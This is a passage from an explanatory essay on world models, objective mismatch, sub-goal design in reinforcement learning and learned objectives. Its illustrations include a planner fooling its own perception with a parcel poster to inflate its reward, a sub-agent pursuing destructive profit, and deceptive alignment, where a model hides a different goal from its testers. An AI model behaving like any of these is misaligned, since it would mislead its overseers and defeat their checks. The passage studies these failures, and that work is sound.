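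Lambert and colleagues suggested giving more weight to data close to a good sequence of actions. This helped the cart learn from small datasets. But performance got worse when they used only data very close to the best sequence, because the model then had too little data on what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires knowing a good sequence in advance, which is often what the robot is supposed to find.

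Modular systems have this problem too. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers of self-driving cars typically build the part that forecasts other vehicles' paths separately from the controller. The combined system can fail even when each part passes its own test.

### Letting the score shape the predictions

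Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to fix the mismatch, and sorted the methods into four families:

- Distribution correction compensates for training data that doesn't match what the current policy, or the real environment, would produce.
- Control as inference treats planning as a problem in probability and derives the training objectives for the model and the policy from it.
- Value equivalence requires the model to give correct values, and lets it be wrong about everything else.
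- Differentiable planning passes the gradient of the final result back through the planner and into the model, which is end-to-end training.

Some of these methods deliberately produce false predictions. One method based on control as inference trains the model and the policy on a single formula. Wei and colleagues give the model that is best according to this formula:

$$\hat M(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; M(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

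Here $M$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of reaching that state. Suppose a street is clear half the time, and finding it clear is worth 1 point more than finding it blocked. The formula multiplies the odds of a clear street by $e \approx 2.72$, so the best model gives a clear street a probability of 73%.

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) control this kind of optimism better. They train the model and the policy to raise a lower bound on the reward the system can expect in the real environment. A classifier learns to tell the model's predictions from real events, and the objective penalizes predictions that look unrealistic. However, Wei and colleagues report that the model tended to place goals closer than they really were. This helped the agent learn when rewards were rare, but a depot manager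 who used the same forecasts to plan staff shifts would get the shifts wrong.

Other methods make the model's predictions pessimistic. RAMBO, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, trains its model to predict low values in situations the data doesn't cover, so the policy avoids them.

Biased models are also hard to repair. If an engineer corrects one false prediction, the robot may behave worse, because the policy may have relied on several errors that offset each other. Wei and colleagues therefore expect such models to be harder to understand and edit than models trained for accuracy.

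### MuZero's model

The best-known world model trained for success is the one in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches through future moves using the exact rules of the game, while MuZero learns the model it searches with. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and also learned to play Atari games.

MuZero first turns the current observation into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Its dynamics network takes that state and a possible action, and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. A second network predicts a value and a policy from each internal state. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives the training loss, which adds up three errors for each step the model looks ahead:

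$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left(\ell_{\text{policy}}^{\,k} + \ell_{\text{value}}^{\,k} + \ell_{\text{reward}}^{\,k}\right)$$

MuZero trains its reward prediction to match the reward the agent received, its policy to match how often its search tried each action, and its value prediction to match a combination of real rewards and the search's own estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that no term in the loss compares the predicted next state with the real one. A delivery robot built this way would never have to predict what a street looks like, only how many points each action leads to.

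In principle, this should give a model that predicts value correctly and spends no capacity on irrelevant detail. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training 80 MuZero agents on three simple environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well over a few steps, but their errors grew with every further step, even for actions the agents would normally choose. The errors were larger still for sequences of actions the agents rarely chose.

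The researchers then had the agents plan without their learned policy, which normally steers the search towards promising actions. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random playouts inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. Planning worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. With the learned policy restored, the search stayed mostly among actions for which the model was accurate. MuZero's model therefore seems reliable mainly for actions close to those the agent already takes. The three environments are small, though, and He and colleagues caution against applying the result to systems with additional training losses.

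### Using the model for a new task

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable while an agent has one task, but becomes a critical problem when the environment changes. A change of task can be just as serious. If the robot's owner starts to penalize noise, a model trained only on delivery points may contain nothing about noise.

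Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this on a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as a colour, have no effect on the task. The researchers added errors to perfect models and controlled which numbers the errors affected. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the errors were only in the irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time when they were mostly in the relevant ones.

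Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was the right one, and reaching the wrong one ended the attempt. Errors about the colour, previously harmless, now mattered, and the ranking of models with the same total error reversed. Because the grid was small, they could calculate exactly which numbers mattered. They also tried to estimate this from a learned model, as an engineer would have to do with a real robot, but got a negative result.

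One possible remedy is to keep part of the model independent of the task. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) note in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that neural world models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. Their model predicts reward only from explicit symbols, which for the delivery robot might be "holding parcel" or "at door". It can adapt to a new reward without further experience as long as that reward depends on the same symbols, so the robot could adapt to a penalty for noise only if one of the symbols represented noise.

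Another remedy is to train on many tasks. Suppose a forecaster has to say correctly, for each route, whether the robot can arrive within 19 minutes, 20 minutes, 21 minutes and so on. Predicting 30 and 32 minutes no longer works, because only forecasts within a minute of the truth pass. More generally, Wei and colleagues describe how fewer models qualify as a model has to give correct values for more policies and value functions, until only the true one remains.

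This makes the choice between accuracy and success much less stark for a general-purpose system, since a model that serves very many tasks has to be accurate about most things anyway. Training it to predict is then attractive, because every observation supplies a correct answer, while rewards can be rare. But no model can be accurate about everything, so there is still a choice about what to leave out.

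Experiments on transfer are encouraging but don't settle how a world model's accuracy affects it. TD-MPC2, a system that learns to predict values, rewards and its own future internal states, was trained on 80 control tasks. When its developers adapted it to new tasks, it did almost twice as well as a system trained from scratch. They didn't check whether its model had become more accurate, and Wei and colleagues still considered the link between accuracy and transfer an open question in 2023.

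Predicting future states can improve the prediction of value. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) compares versions of a robot's world model and finds that the one trained to predict only value was the fastest. However, it predicted value less accurately than a version that also predicted future states. By contrast, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues that AI agents that run machine-learning experiments do better with a model trained on the results of real runs to predict only the reward of an action.

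A shared model also isn't always better than learning each task separately. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares planning with a shared model to imitating an expert. In its theoretical analysis, planning does better only when there are very many tasks, and the number required grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a task. The planner also needs a way to evaluate success on new tasks.

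### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in 2022 that keeps the world model's training separate from the system's goals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in missing information and predicts what could happen next.
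- The cost module returns one number for how bad a state is. It consists of a fixed intrinsic cost for the present and a trained critic that predicts future intrinsic costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The short-term memory stores current and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction. The actor proposes turning left, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module returns an immediate cost of 3 and a future cost of 5, a total of 8. For going straight, it returns 1 and 9, a total of 10. The actor therefore selects the left turn. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan and then plans again from what it observes.

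All the planning tries to optimize one number, but the world model learns mostly by prediction. LeCun's preferred method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network summarizes the present, for example a piece of video, and another summarizes what comes next. A third network predicts the second summary from the first. Because it predicts a summary instead of the video itself, the model can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A summary that was always zero would be perfectly predictable but useless, so training also pushes the summaries to retain as much information as possible.

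This separation depends on how engineers use the gradient of the cost. During planning, they can pass it back through the world model to improve the proposed action without changing the model's parameters. If they also used it to change those parameters, the model could lower the predicted cost by predicting clear streets. Meta AI lists both planning and learning as uses of this gradient. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* asks whether the modules would stay cleanly separated, and warns that a world model trained end to end might start to learn a policy of its own.

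The essay's main objection is that LeCun wants the cost to include "safety guardrails" but doesn't say what they are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. In the comments, one reader complains that LeCun ignores how hard it is to write down human values. Another points out that a cost about people has to refer to the world model's representation of them, and that the model's internal states may be hard to interpret and may change as it learns. Training the world model for prediction therefore doesn't remove the problem of choosing the objective. LeCun's supporters reply that engineers can add and improve safeguards as they test real systems, as they do with cars.

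Readers also disagreed about whether the design has a single objective. The configurator can change the cost from one task to the next, so the system's choices over time may not all minimize the same function, but at each moment it plans to minimize a single number.

The evidence so far mostly concerns the world model. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested two families of JEPA-style models on five simulated tasks. For each of 18 combinations of model, task and training method, they had the model choose among the same 128 possible plans and ran every plan in the simulator. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18, but clearly improved the choice of plan in only 7. On a cube-moving task, error fell by 23% and the model chose a different plan 80% of the time, but the new plan was better in 13% of cases and worse in 16%.

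Removing an error that shifts all the forecasts equally doesn't help because, as with model 2 in the two-route example, the error doesn't affect the choice. Lu and colleagues therefore left the models alone and changed how the planner uses them. For each plan, the planner takes the costs predicted by three separately trained models, puts them on a common scale and averages them. It also penalizes plans on which the models disagree. In a task that involved pushing a block into position, this raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%, but required running three models instead of one.

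*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests a similar split between prediction and evaluation in games. One model learned to predict the next observation, and a separate critic scored how good each predicted result was. Choosing actions this way succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 70.4% when the critic scored the true results. So a model trained mostly for prediction was good enough for most of the critic's decisions.

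LeCun has since left Meta to pursue his ideas at a new company, AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that AMI raised about $1 billion in its first funding round and is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. That understanding is a goal, and the experiments above test only parts of the design, in simulation.

### Active inference

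Active inference, an approach that began in neuroscience, tries to use one quantity for both perception and action. That quantity is free energy. If $q(s)$ is the system's belief about the state of the world and $o$ is what it observes, then

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from the best possible one given the observation. The second is large when the observation is surprising.

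Suppose a street is equally likely to be clear or blocked. The robot's camera reports a queue 80% of the time when the street is blocked and 20% of the time when it is clear. If the camera reports a queue, the robot should put the probability that the street is blocked at 80%. If it stays at 50%, its free energy is 0.92, and correcting the belief lowers this to 0.69. So far, minimizing free energy is the same as training for accuracy.

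To choose actions, the designer encodes preferences as expected observations. For example, the robot "expects" to see its parcels arrive on time with a probability of 90%. It then picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, which adds a penalty for unexpected results and subtracts the information that the action should provide. Suppose route B crosses a bridge that is open half the time, and taking it would reveal whether the bridge is open:

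| | Chance of arriving on time | Penalty | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 80% | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Route B | 60% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The robot takes route B to learn about the bridge, although its parcel is more likely to be late. That could be sensible if it crosses the bridge every day. But this objective gives the information the same weight even if the robot will never go there again, so it can also reward accuracy about the wrong things.

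Treating preferences as expectations can also distort perception. If the robot used its 90% expectation when interpreting a blurred image of a doorstep, it would tend to conclude that the parcel had arrived. Common designs avoid this by keeping the preferences in a separate table used only for planning, but planning and perception then use different formulas. Wei and colleagues describe it as an open question whether active inference has a unified objective.

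AXIOM, which the company VERSES presented in 2025, is a prominent recent example. It describes a scene as a set of moving objects and learns how they interact. It learned simple video games from 10,000 steps of play each. Its developers designed those games for the test, and their few coloured shapes suit AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects. Its success in these games is good evidence that it learns quickly, but it doesn't show much about how AXIOM would handle a city street.

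### A planner that fools its own perception

Even when engineers train the world model only for accuracy, the planner can still affect what the model learns. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent in which one part aims to form accurate beliefs, and another chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge its success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may score higher by giving the first part false beliefs than by achieving its goal.

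The delivery robot could do this if its planner earned 10 points whenever perception reported a parcel on a doorstep. A real delivery takes 20 minutes, so the planner can earn 30 points an hour by making deliveries. If pointing the camera at a poster of a parcel takes 1 minute and perception counts each look as a new delivery, the planner can earn 600 points an hour. Perception isn't trying to deceive anyone, and its training never rewarded false reports.

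Demski and Garrabrant concede that it isn't very realistic to treat the two parts as separate agents with their own goals. They use the example to argue for "robustness to relative scale", meaning that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. A generative adversarial network is a familiar example of a design that does depend on this. One network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. If either gets too strong, training can fail because the other no longer gets a useful signal.

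Another objection is that the agent's main flaw is a lack of information. If the perception system received the information that the robot had just turned its camera towards a poster, it could discount the image. A planner that scored predicted deliveries instead of predicted reports would also give the poster plan 0 points. Both remedies need a world model that can distinguish a delivery from a picture of one, and training may not produce such a model if the two always occurred together in the data.

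Demski and Garrabrant add that a belief-forming part that is too strong could also cause trouble. If its only objective were accurate prediction and it could influence the robot's actions, it might keep the robot in the depot, where nothing surprising happens. Ordinary training makes this unlikely, because it adjusts the model to fit existing data and doesn't reward making future data easier to predict. The risk would be greater if engineers selected models by their accuracy after months of controlling a robot.

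A simpler conflict arises when the robot collects new data. The world model would predict crushing better if the gripper squeezed a few hundred parcels until they broke. Customers would not want that, so the delivery objective has to limit which experiments the robot performs, even if the world model is trained only for accuracy.

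## Keeping sub-goals tied to the main objective

The delivery robot can't plan a trip across the city one move at a time. If a trip takes 20 moves and the robot has four choices for each, there are $4^{20}$ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. If the robot already has three good places to pass on the way, it can plan four legs of five moves instead, with 1,024 sequences per leg and 4,096 in total. Each of those places is a sub-goal, a smaller target that the planner gives to a part as a step towards the main objective. But the part may reach its sub-goal in a way that makes the rest of the trip worse.

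### The house and the stairs

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a system that builds houses. The house needs stairs, but a part whose only goal is to build stairs might run them across the front door or use up the timber for the roof. The sub-goal therefore has to "point back" to the house. But if the part carries the whole objective, it has to check every staircase against the rooms, the roof and the budget. The system would then contain a second house-builder, and splitting the task would have saved no work.

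The part needs a simpler score, which can be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to get a part to do its job instead of convincing the wider system that it is doing so. If the house-builder judges stairs from photographs, for example, a part trained on those judgements may learn to make stairs that only look solid, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

They also imagine a system that aims to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world to make more money.

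Demski and Garrabrant think such conflicts might not be very hard to avoid when people design the part themselves or the system sets the sub-goal explicitly. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid them, which differ mainly in how much of the main objective the part receives.

### Sub-goals that borrow their value

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a goal system in which only the top goal has value of its own. Every sub-goal gets its value from its predicted effect on the goal above it. In one example, an event has an 83% chance of leading to a state worth 14.81, so the event is worth 12.29.

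Suppose a delivery is worth 40 points, and a robot has an 80% chance of completing it once it is inside the building. Being inside is then worth 32 points. If the only way in is to ask reception for the door code, and this works half the time, asking is worth 16. If the customer cancels the order, all three values drop to zero. If somebody props the door open, asking for the code becomes worthless, but the delivery is still worth 40.

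This does tie sub-goals to the main objective, but the values assigned to them are only as good as the predictions behind them. Yudkowsky notes that a mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire.

Calculating the values also takes a lot of computing. Yudkowsky describes sub-goals as "cached", meaning that the system stores them so it doesn't have to work everything out again. With enough computing power, the system could do without sub-goals and predict how well each possible action serves the top goal. If the robot could check a million sequences per second, checking every sequence for the 20-move trip would take almost 13 days, while planning the four legs would take about 4 thousandths of a second. Smarter algorithms save work when different sequences lead to the same place, but a real street has far more possible situations than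 a small map.

Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. It examined huge numbers of moves but couldn't follow every position to the end of the game, so it also scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features. Pieces matter in chess only as a means of winning.

Since a system can't recalculate everything all the time, some of its stored sub-goals will be out of date. On the Extropians mailing list, an email forum about future technology, Yudkowsky and Billy Brown discussed how to store sub-goals. In February 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI he was designing didn't need explicit goals, and called them a "messy, rigid, and inefficient" way of caching decisions. Brown (1999), in *RE: Comparative AI disasters*, replied that a central list of goals keeps all the parts working towards the same end. When one part adds a sub-goal to the list, the others can start work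 on it at once. When a sub-goal is removed, any part still pursuing it soon detects the change.

A central list would stop the stairs part once the architect had chosen a bungalow. But in a house that did need stairs, the part could still build them across the front door, because the word "stairs" doesn't describe what the house needs from them.

Frequent recalculation can also do harm if the system's model of the world is incomplete. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even when they see no reason to. They can't list everything that might delay them, and missing a flight is much worse than waiting. A robot that recalculated its plan every morning might decide it needs no spare battery charge, because its model doesn't include the detour it will have to take that afternoon.

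### Leaving a room by the wrong door

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a simpler version of the house problem. Suppose the robot is in a room with two doors, has to reach a target outside, and loses 1 point for every step:

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near door** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Far door** | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A designer divides a robot's task between two parts. One gets the robot out of the room as quickly as possible, and the other gets it from the door to the target. Although both parts do their jobs perfectly, the robot takes 13 steps when 9 would have been enough.

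Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, used a similar room to distinguish two standards of success. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the division into sub-tasks allows. It is recursively optimal if each part does the best it can at its own sub-task, given how the parts below it behave. The 13-step route is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the same division into sub-tasks also allowed the robot to leave by the far door.

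The designer's method in this case could be Dietterich's MAXQ, which splits the expected total into two pieces:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the reward from running sub-task $a$ from state $s$, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward from the rest of the larger task $i$. In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi loses 2 points fetching a passenger, loses 8 more driving to the destination and letting the passenger out, and gains 20 for the delivery. So $V$ is −2, $C$ is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total is 10.

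In the room, $C$ is −10 after the near door and −4 after the far one. The system can learn both numbers, but the part that leaves the room trains only on its own score, so neither number affects which door it chooses.

Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because a part that ignores its context can learn its sub-task once, and the system can then reuse it in many larger tasks. The robot can use its skill at leaving the room quickly for any target, but a habit of using the far door would be a mistake if the next target were right outside the near one.

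If the designer wants the 9-step route, they can add a reward that depends on where the part stops. With −10 for the near door and −4 for the far door, the totals become −13 and −9, so the part picks the far door. But someone has to solve the rest of the task to find those two numbers.

Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses for the values of each sub-task's possible endings, solves all the sub-tasks, updates the guesses from the solution and repeats. Dean and Lin proved that it reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the sub-tasks repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the undivided task. Dietterich concluded that, in practice, programmers have to choose the values themselves. He usually gave 0 to acceptable endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others.

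Programmers can easily get this wrong. Suppose the sub-task for a second room ends when the robot reaches the target or leaves that room. From most positions a door is closer than the target, so the robot goes back into the first room. The part responsible for the first room sends it out again, and the robot goes back and forth forever.

The larger task can also pass on some of the context. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can recover hierarchical optimality where it matters by giving a sub-task the relevant facts as parameters. For example, the planner could compare 3 + 10 with 5 + 4 and specify the far door, and the part would only need to learn how to reach a given door. This works well with two doors, but in an office building with 200 exits, the robot would have to learn 200 versions of the sub-task.

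### Keeping the main reward and adding a value for stopping

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each part more of the main objective. They work with options, an option being a policy together with a rule for when to stop. Many earlier methods trained an option to reach some state by the shortest path, whatever it cost on the way. A reward-respecting sub-task keeps the main reward and adds a value for the place where the option stops:

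$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}R_K + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)\right]$$

The rewards $R_1$ to $R_K$ come from the main task, $K$ is the number of steps before the option stops, $S_K$ is the state where it stops, and $z$ is the stopping value. In the room, with no discounting, $z$ is −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one. Adding the rewards along the way gives −13 for the near door and −9 for the far one, so the option takes the far door.

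Choosing a staircase design works the same way. Suppose one design uses 5 points' worth of timber and labour and leads to a house worth 100, while another uses 3 but blocks the front door and leads to a house worth 60. The net values are 95 and 57, so the first design is better. The part that designs the stairs doesn't need a model of roof-building, because a single number, the value of the house, represents everything that comes after the stairs.

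But if the stopping value were always the system's best estimate of the future, the part would be solving the main task again. Sutton and colleagues point out that this would probably add nothing new, which is the second house-builder in mathematical form. They therefore make each sub-task slightly different from the main one by adding a bonus for some feature of the state:

$$z(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w - w)\,x(s)$$

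Here $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of stopping in state $s$ for the main task, and $x(s)$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The weight $w$ is how much the feature currently adds to the estimate, and $\bar w$ is one of the highest values $w$ has had.

Suppose the feature is "at the charging point", which is worth 0 when the battery is full and 8 when it is low. With a full battery, the robot gets a bonus of $(8-0) \times 1 = 8$ for stopping there. It can therefore learn how to get there before it needs to, and planning can use the option when the battery runs down. The robot still loses the usual 30 points if it crushes a parcel on the way.

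The bonus has to be moderate. If the designer adds 2 points for leaving by the near door, that door totals −11 and the far door −9, so the part still uses the far door. With a bonus of 6, the near door's total rises to −7 and the part switches to it. The stopping values also have to be accurate. If the robot wrongly believes that the corridor beyond the far door is blocked and sets that door's stopping value at −12 instead of −4, it will take the near door even without a bonus.

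### What the experiments found

Sutton and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The robot earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the second room and lost 1 for each step in a penalty area between the start and the hallway, so the best path went around that area. One planner used only single moves, another also had an option for taking the shortest path to the hallway, and a third had a reward-respecting option for reaching it.

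All three planners eventually found the best path. The one with the reward-respecting option was much faster than the others, and the one with the shortest-path option was slower than the one that used only single moves. The shortest path crossed the penalty area, so it was rarely part of a good plan, but the planner still spent time considering it.

The researchers also varied the bonus weight. At 1, the option avoided the penalty area, while at 100 it took the shortest path straight through. Rewards lost 1% of their value with each step of delay, so an extra step reduced a 100-point bonus by about 1 point, as much as the penalty for a step in the penalty area. At 10, the option's path was in between and planning was still fast.

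A larger test used four rooms, and moves went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then by eigenoptions, which use the layout of the rooms and ignore the main reward. Options from the option-critic method came last, although that method trains its options on the main reward alone. Without separate stopping values, it rarely learned four distinct and useful options, and its value estimates were poor in places it seldom visited. So keeping the main reward is not enough to produce useful sub-goals.

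In the end, the planner that used only single moves scored slightly higher than all the others. Sutton and colleagues caution that the difference may not be significant, because the scores were estimates. But it is what we would expect if sub-goals mainly save time. In these tests the planner could always choose single moves instead of an option, so a bad sub-goal could slow it down but not force it into a bad plan. The part that leaves the room in the MAXQ example is more dangerous, because the planner there cannot overrule that part's choice of door.

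These were tiny worlds, and the researchers chose the hallways as sub-goals by hand. An AI in an unfamiliar building would have to work out for itself which features to use as sub-goals.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for an agent that does this. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a design that learns a world model and plans with it, and in which every component keeps learning all the time. In the announcement of a 2026 lecture by Sutton, MIT CSAIL lists five steps that the agent repeats:

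1. Create a new feature.
2. Set a sub-problem of achieving that feature.
3. Learn to solve the sub-problem.
4. Learn a model of what the solution does.
5. Plan with that model.

For example, the delivery robot might create the feature "lift doors open" and set itself the problem of opening them. It learns to press the button and wait, then learns that this usually takes 40 seconds and lets it reach other floors. When a parcel is for the fifth floor, the planner can use the whole sequence as a single step.

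The agent is given one main reward but no list of sub-goals. The 2022 paper, which named Oak as a future extension, suggested that how useful the agent's features are for learning and planning should influence which features it creates. A feature that never helps the robot earn points should then stop producing sub-goals.

The 2022 experiments covered steps 2 to 5 one after another, with features the researchers supplied. OaK would run all the steps at the same time. Sutton told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that he couldn't show large-scale examples, mainly because the design needs reliable continual learning, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. Researchers also haven't worked out how an agent should build new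 features from the ones it has.

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. That month he said in Shanghai that OaK was complete in theory but that nobody could build it immediately, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026).

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) have made progress on choosing features. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, they note that most methods set sub-goals that specify every aspect of a situation. For the robot, this would be like having one sub-goal for open lift doors on a rainy Monday and another for a dry Tuesday. Each option then works in only a few situations, and the number of options grows until it interferes with the main task. Their algorithm instead picks a few relevant features for each sub-goal. It explored quickly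 in three image-based environments with rare rewards, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

This supports OaK's use of individual features as sub-goals in a harder setting than a small grid. It provides less evidence about keeping those sub-goals tied to the main reward, because the method relies on intrinsic motivation (rewards the agent generates for itself).

### Can limits replace a link to the main objective?

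Some readers of Demski and Garrabrant reply that a sub-goal doesn't have to point back if it has strict limits. People writing an essay don't keep asking how each sentence serves their aims in life. They try to write a good essay, in an afternoon, using methods they have used before. An AI's parts could work in the same way, with little time and a short list of permitted actions. (Comprehensive AI services would apply a similar idea on a much larger scale.)

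This works for a restricted version of the money-making sub-agent. Suppose it can only set the prices of 50 products in an online shop, for one day, within 10% of their usual level. If even the lowest permitted prices cover the shop's costs, the worst it can do is lose a day's sales. The result would be acceptable even if the sub-agent were extremely intelligent and had no information about the wider goal. The designer has applied the main objective in advance by permitting only tolerable outputs.

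Limits work less well when ordinary actions can do damage. Suppose the delivery robot's gripper has 5 minutes to unload 20 parcels from a van, using only its standard lifts. Each intact parcel earns 10 points, and each crushed parcel loses 30. Slow lifts would take 8 minutes and crush nothing, earning 200 points. To meet the limit, the gripper uses fast lifts and crushes 2 parcels, which leaves $18 \times 10 - 2 \times 30 = 120$ points. Unless saving 3 minutes is worth more than 80 points, the robot would have done better without the time limit.

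The designer could forbid fast lifts for glass, but would then have to anticipate wet cardboard, cakes and everything else that breaks. It is easier to give the gripper the scores for intact and crushed parcels, plus a value for each minute saved, as in a reward-respecting sub-task. The gripper still doesn't need information about customers, streets or the rest of the day's route.

One compromise is to let a part use familiar methods freely and check only new ones against the main objective, as the essay writer does before trying something unusual. This saves a lot of computation, but the part has to recognise when a situation is new. In the van, all the lifts are familiar and only the contents of the parcels have changed, so the gripper may never make the check.

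## Objectives that training creates inside a model

Engineers can look up a sub-goal that a planner gives the gripper, but training can also produce a goal that nobody wrote down. This goal may differ from the objective the engineers trained the model on, even if they specified that objective perfectly and the model got the highest possible score.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel it leaves at a customer's door. In the city where it trains, every customer's door is red and nothing else is. A robot with the goal "reach the door" earns full points there, and so does a robot with the goal "reach something red". Training changes the parameters according to the score, so it doesn't favor either goal. A million more deliveries in the same city wouldn't change this, because both robots would get all of them right.

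The engineers then move the robot to a city with blue doors and red postboxes. If it learned the second goal, it still avoids cyclists and carries parcels without crushing them, but leaves every parcel beside a postbox. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where a model's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

### How training could produce a model with its own goal

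The red doors come from a maze example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If training finds a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

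Their argument has four premises:

1. On some tasks, a model that searches does better than one that only applies fixed rules.
2. Training can find models that search.
3. Training selects models by their outputs, so it can produce any learned objective that leads to good outputs on the training data.
4. Once training is over, the learned objective determines what the model does in new situations.

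If all four hold, a capable model may competently pursue something its engineers never asked for.

To support the idea that search pays, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can spend a total effort of $P$. Building a search process that contributes $x$ in every situation costs $f(x)$, and training divides the remaining effort among the $N$ situations as ready-made rules. The total for each situation is then

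$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and a search process that contributes 20 uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 1,000/10 = 100 for each, while a mixture of rules and search provides 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, rules alone provide 10 and the mixture provides 26. So fixed rules are better for a robot that always drives the same few streets, and adding search is better for one that could be sent anywhere.

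The formula exaggerates the advantage of search because it assumes that rules for one situation are useless in the others, when most streets have a lot in common. But training may also produce search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for finding a way through a long maze takes less space to store than every turn.

It is less clear whether training can find a search process. Training works by small changes, and part of a search algorithm may not improve performance, so training could get stuck before it reaches the complete one. Hubinger and colleagues expect large networks with memory to make learned search more likely, and limits on computing time to make it less likely. A hand-written search program, like AlphaZero's, also leaves less for the network to learn. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that many narrow systems, each trained on a restricted task, might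 avoid the problem better than one general system. This would be an advantage of modular designs, but they call the conditions for learned search "very poorly understood".

The red doors illustrate why selecting a model by its outputs doesn't determine its goal. In new situations, a trained network computes its actions without using the training score, so the score can't correct it unless training resumes. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a very capable model behaves as if it had the intended objective although it has another. Good test results would then be weak evidence about its goal.

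The argument also relies on the assumption that a model that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues mention this assumption only in a footnote, and concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

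When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. Moving right had earned as many points in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

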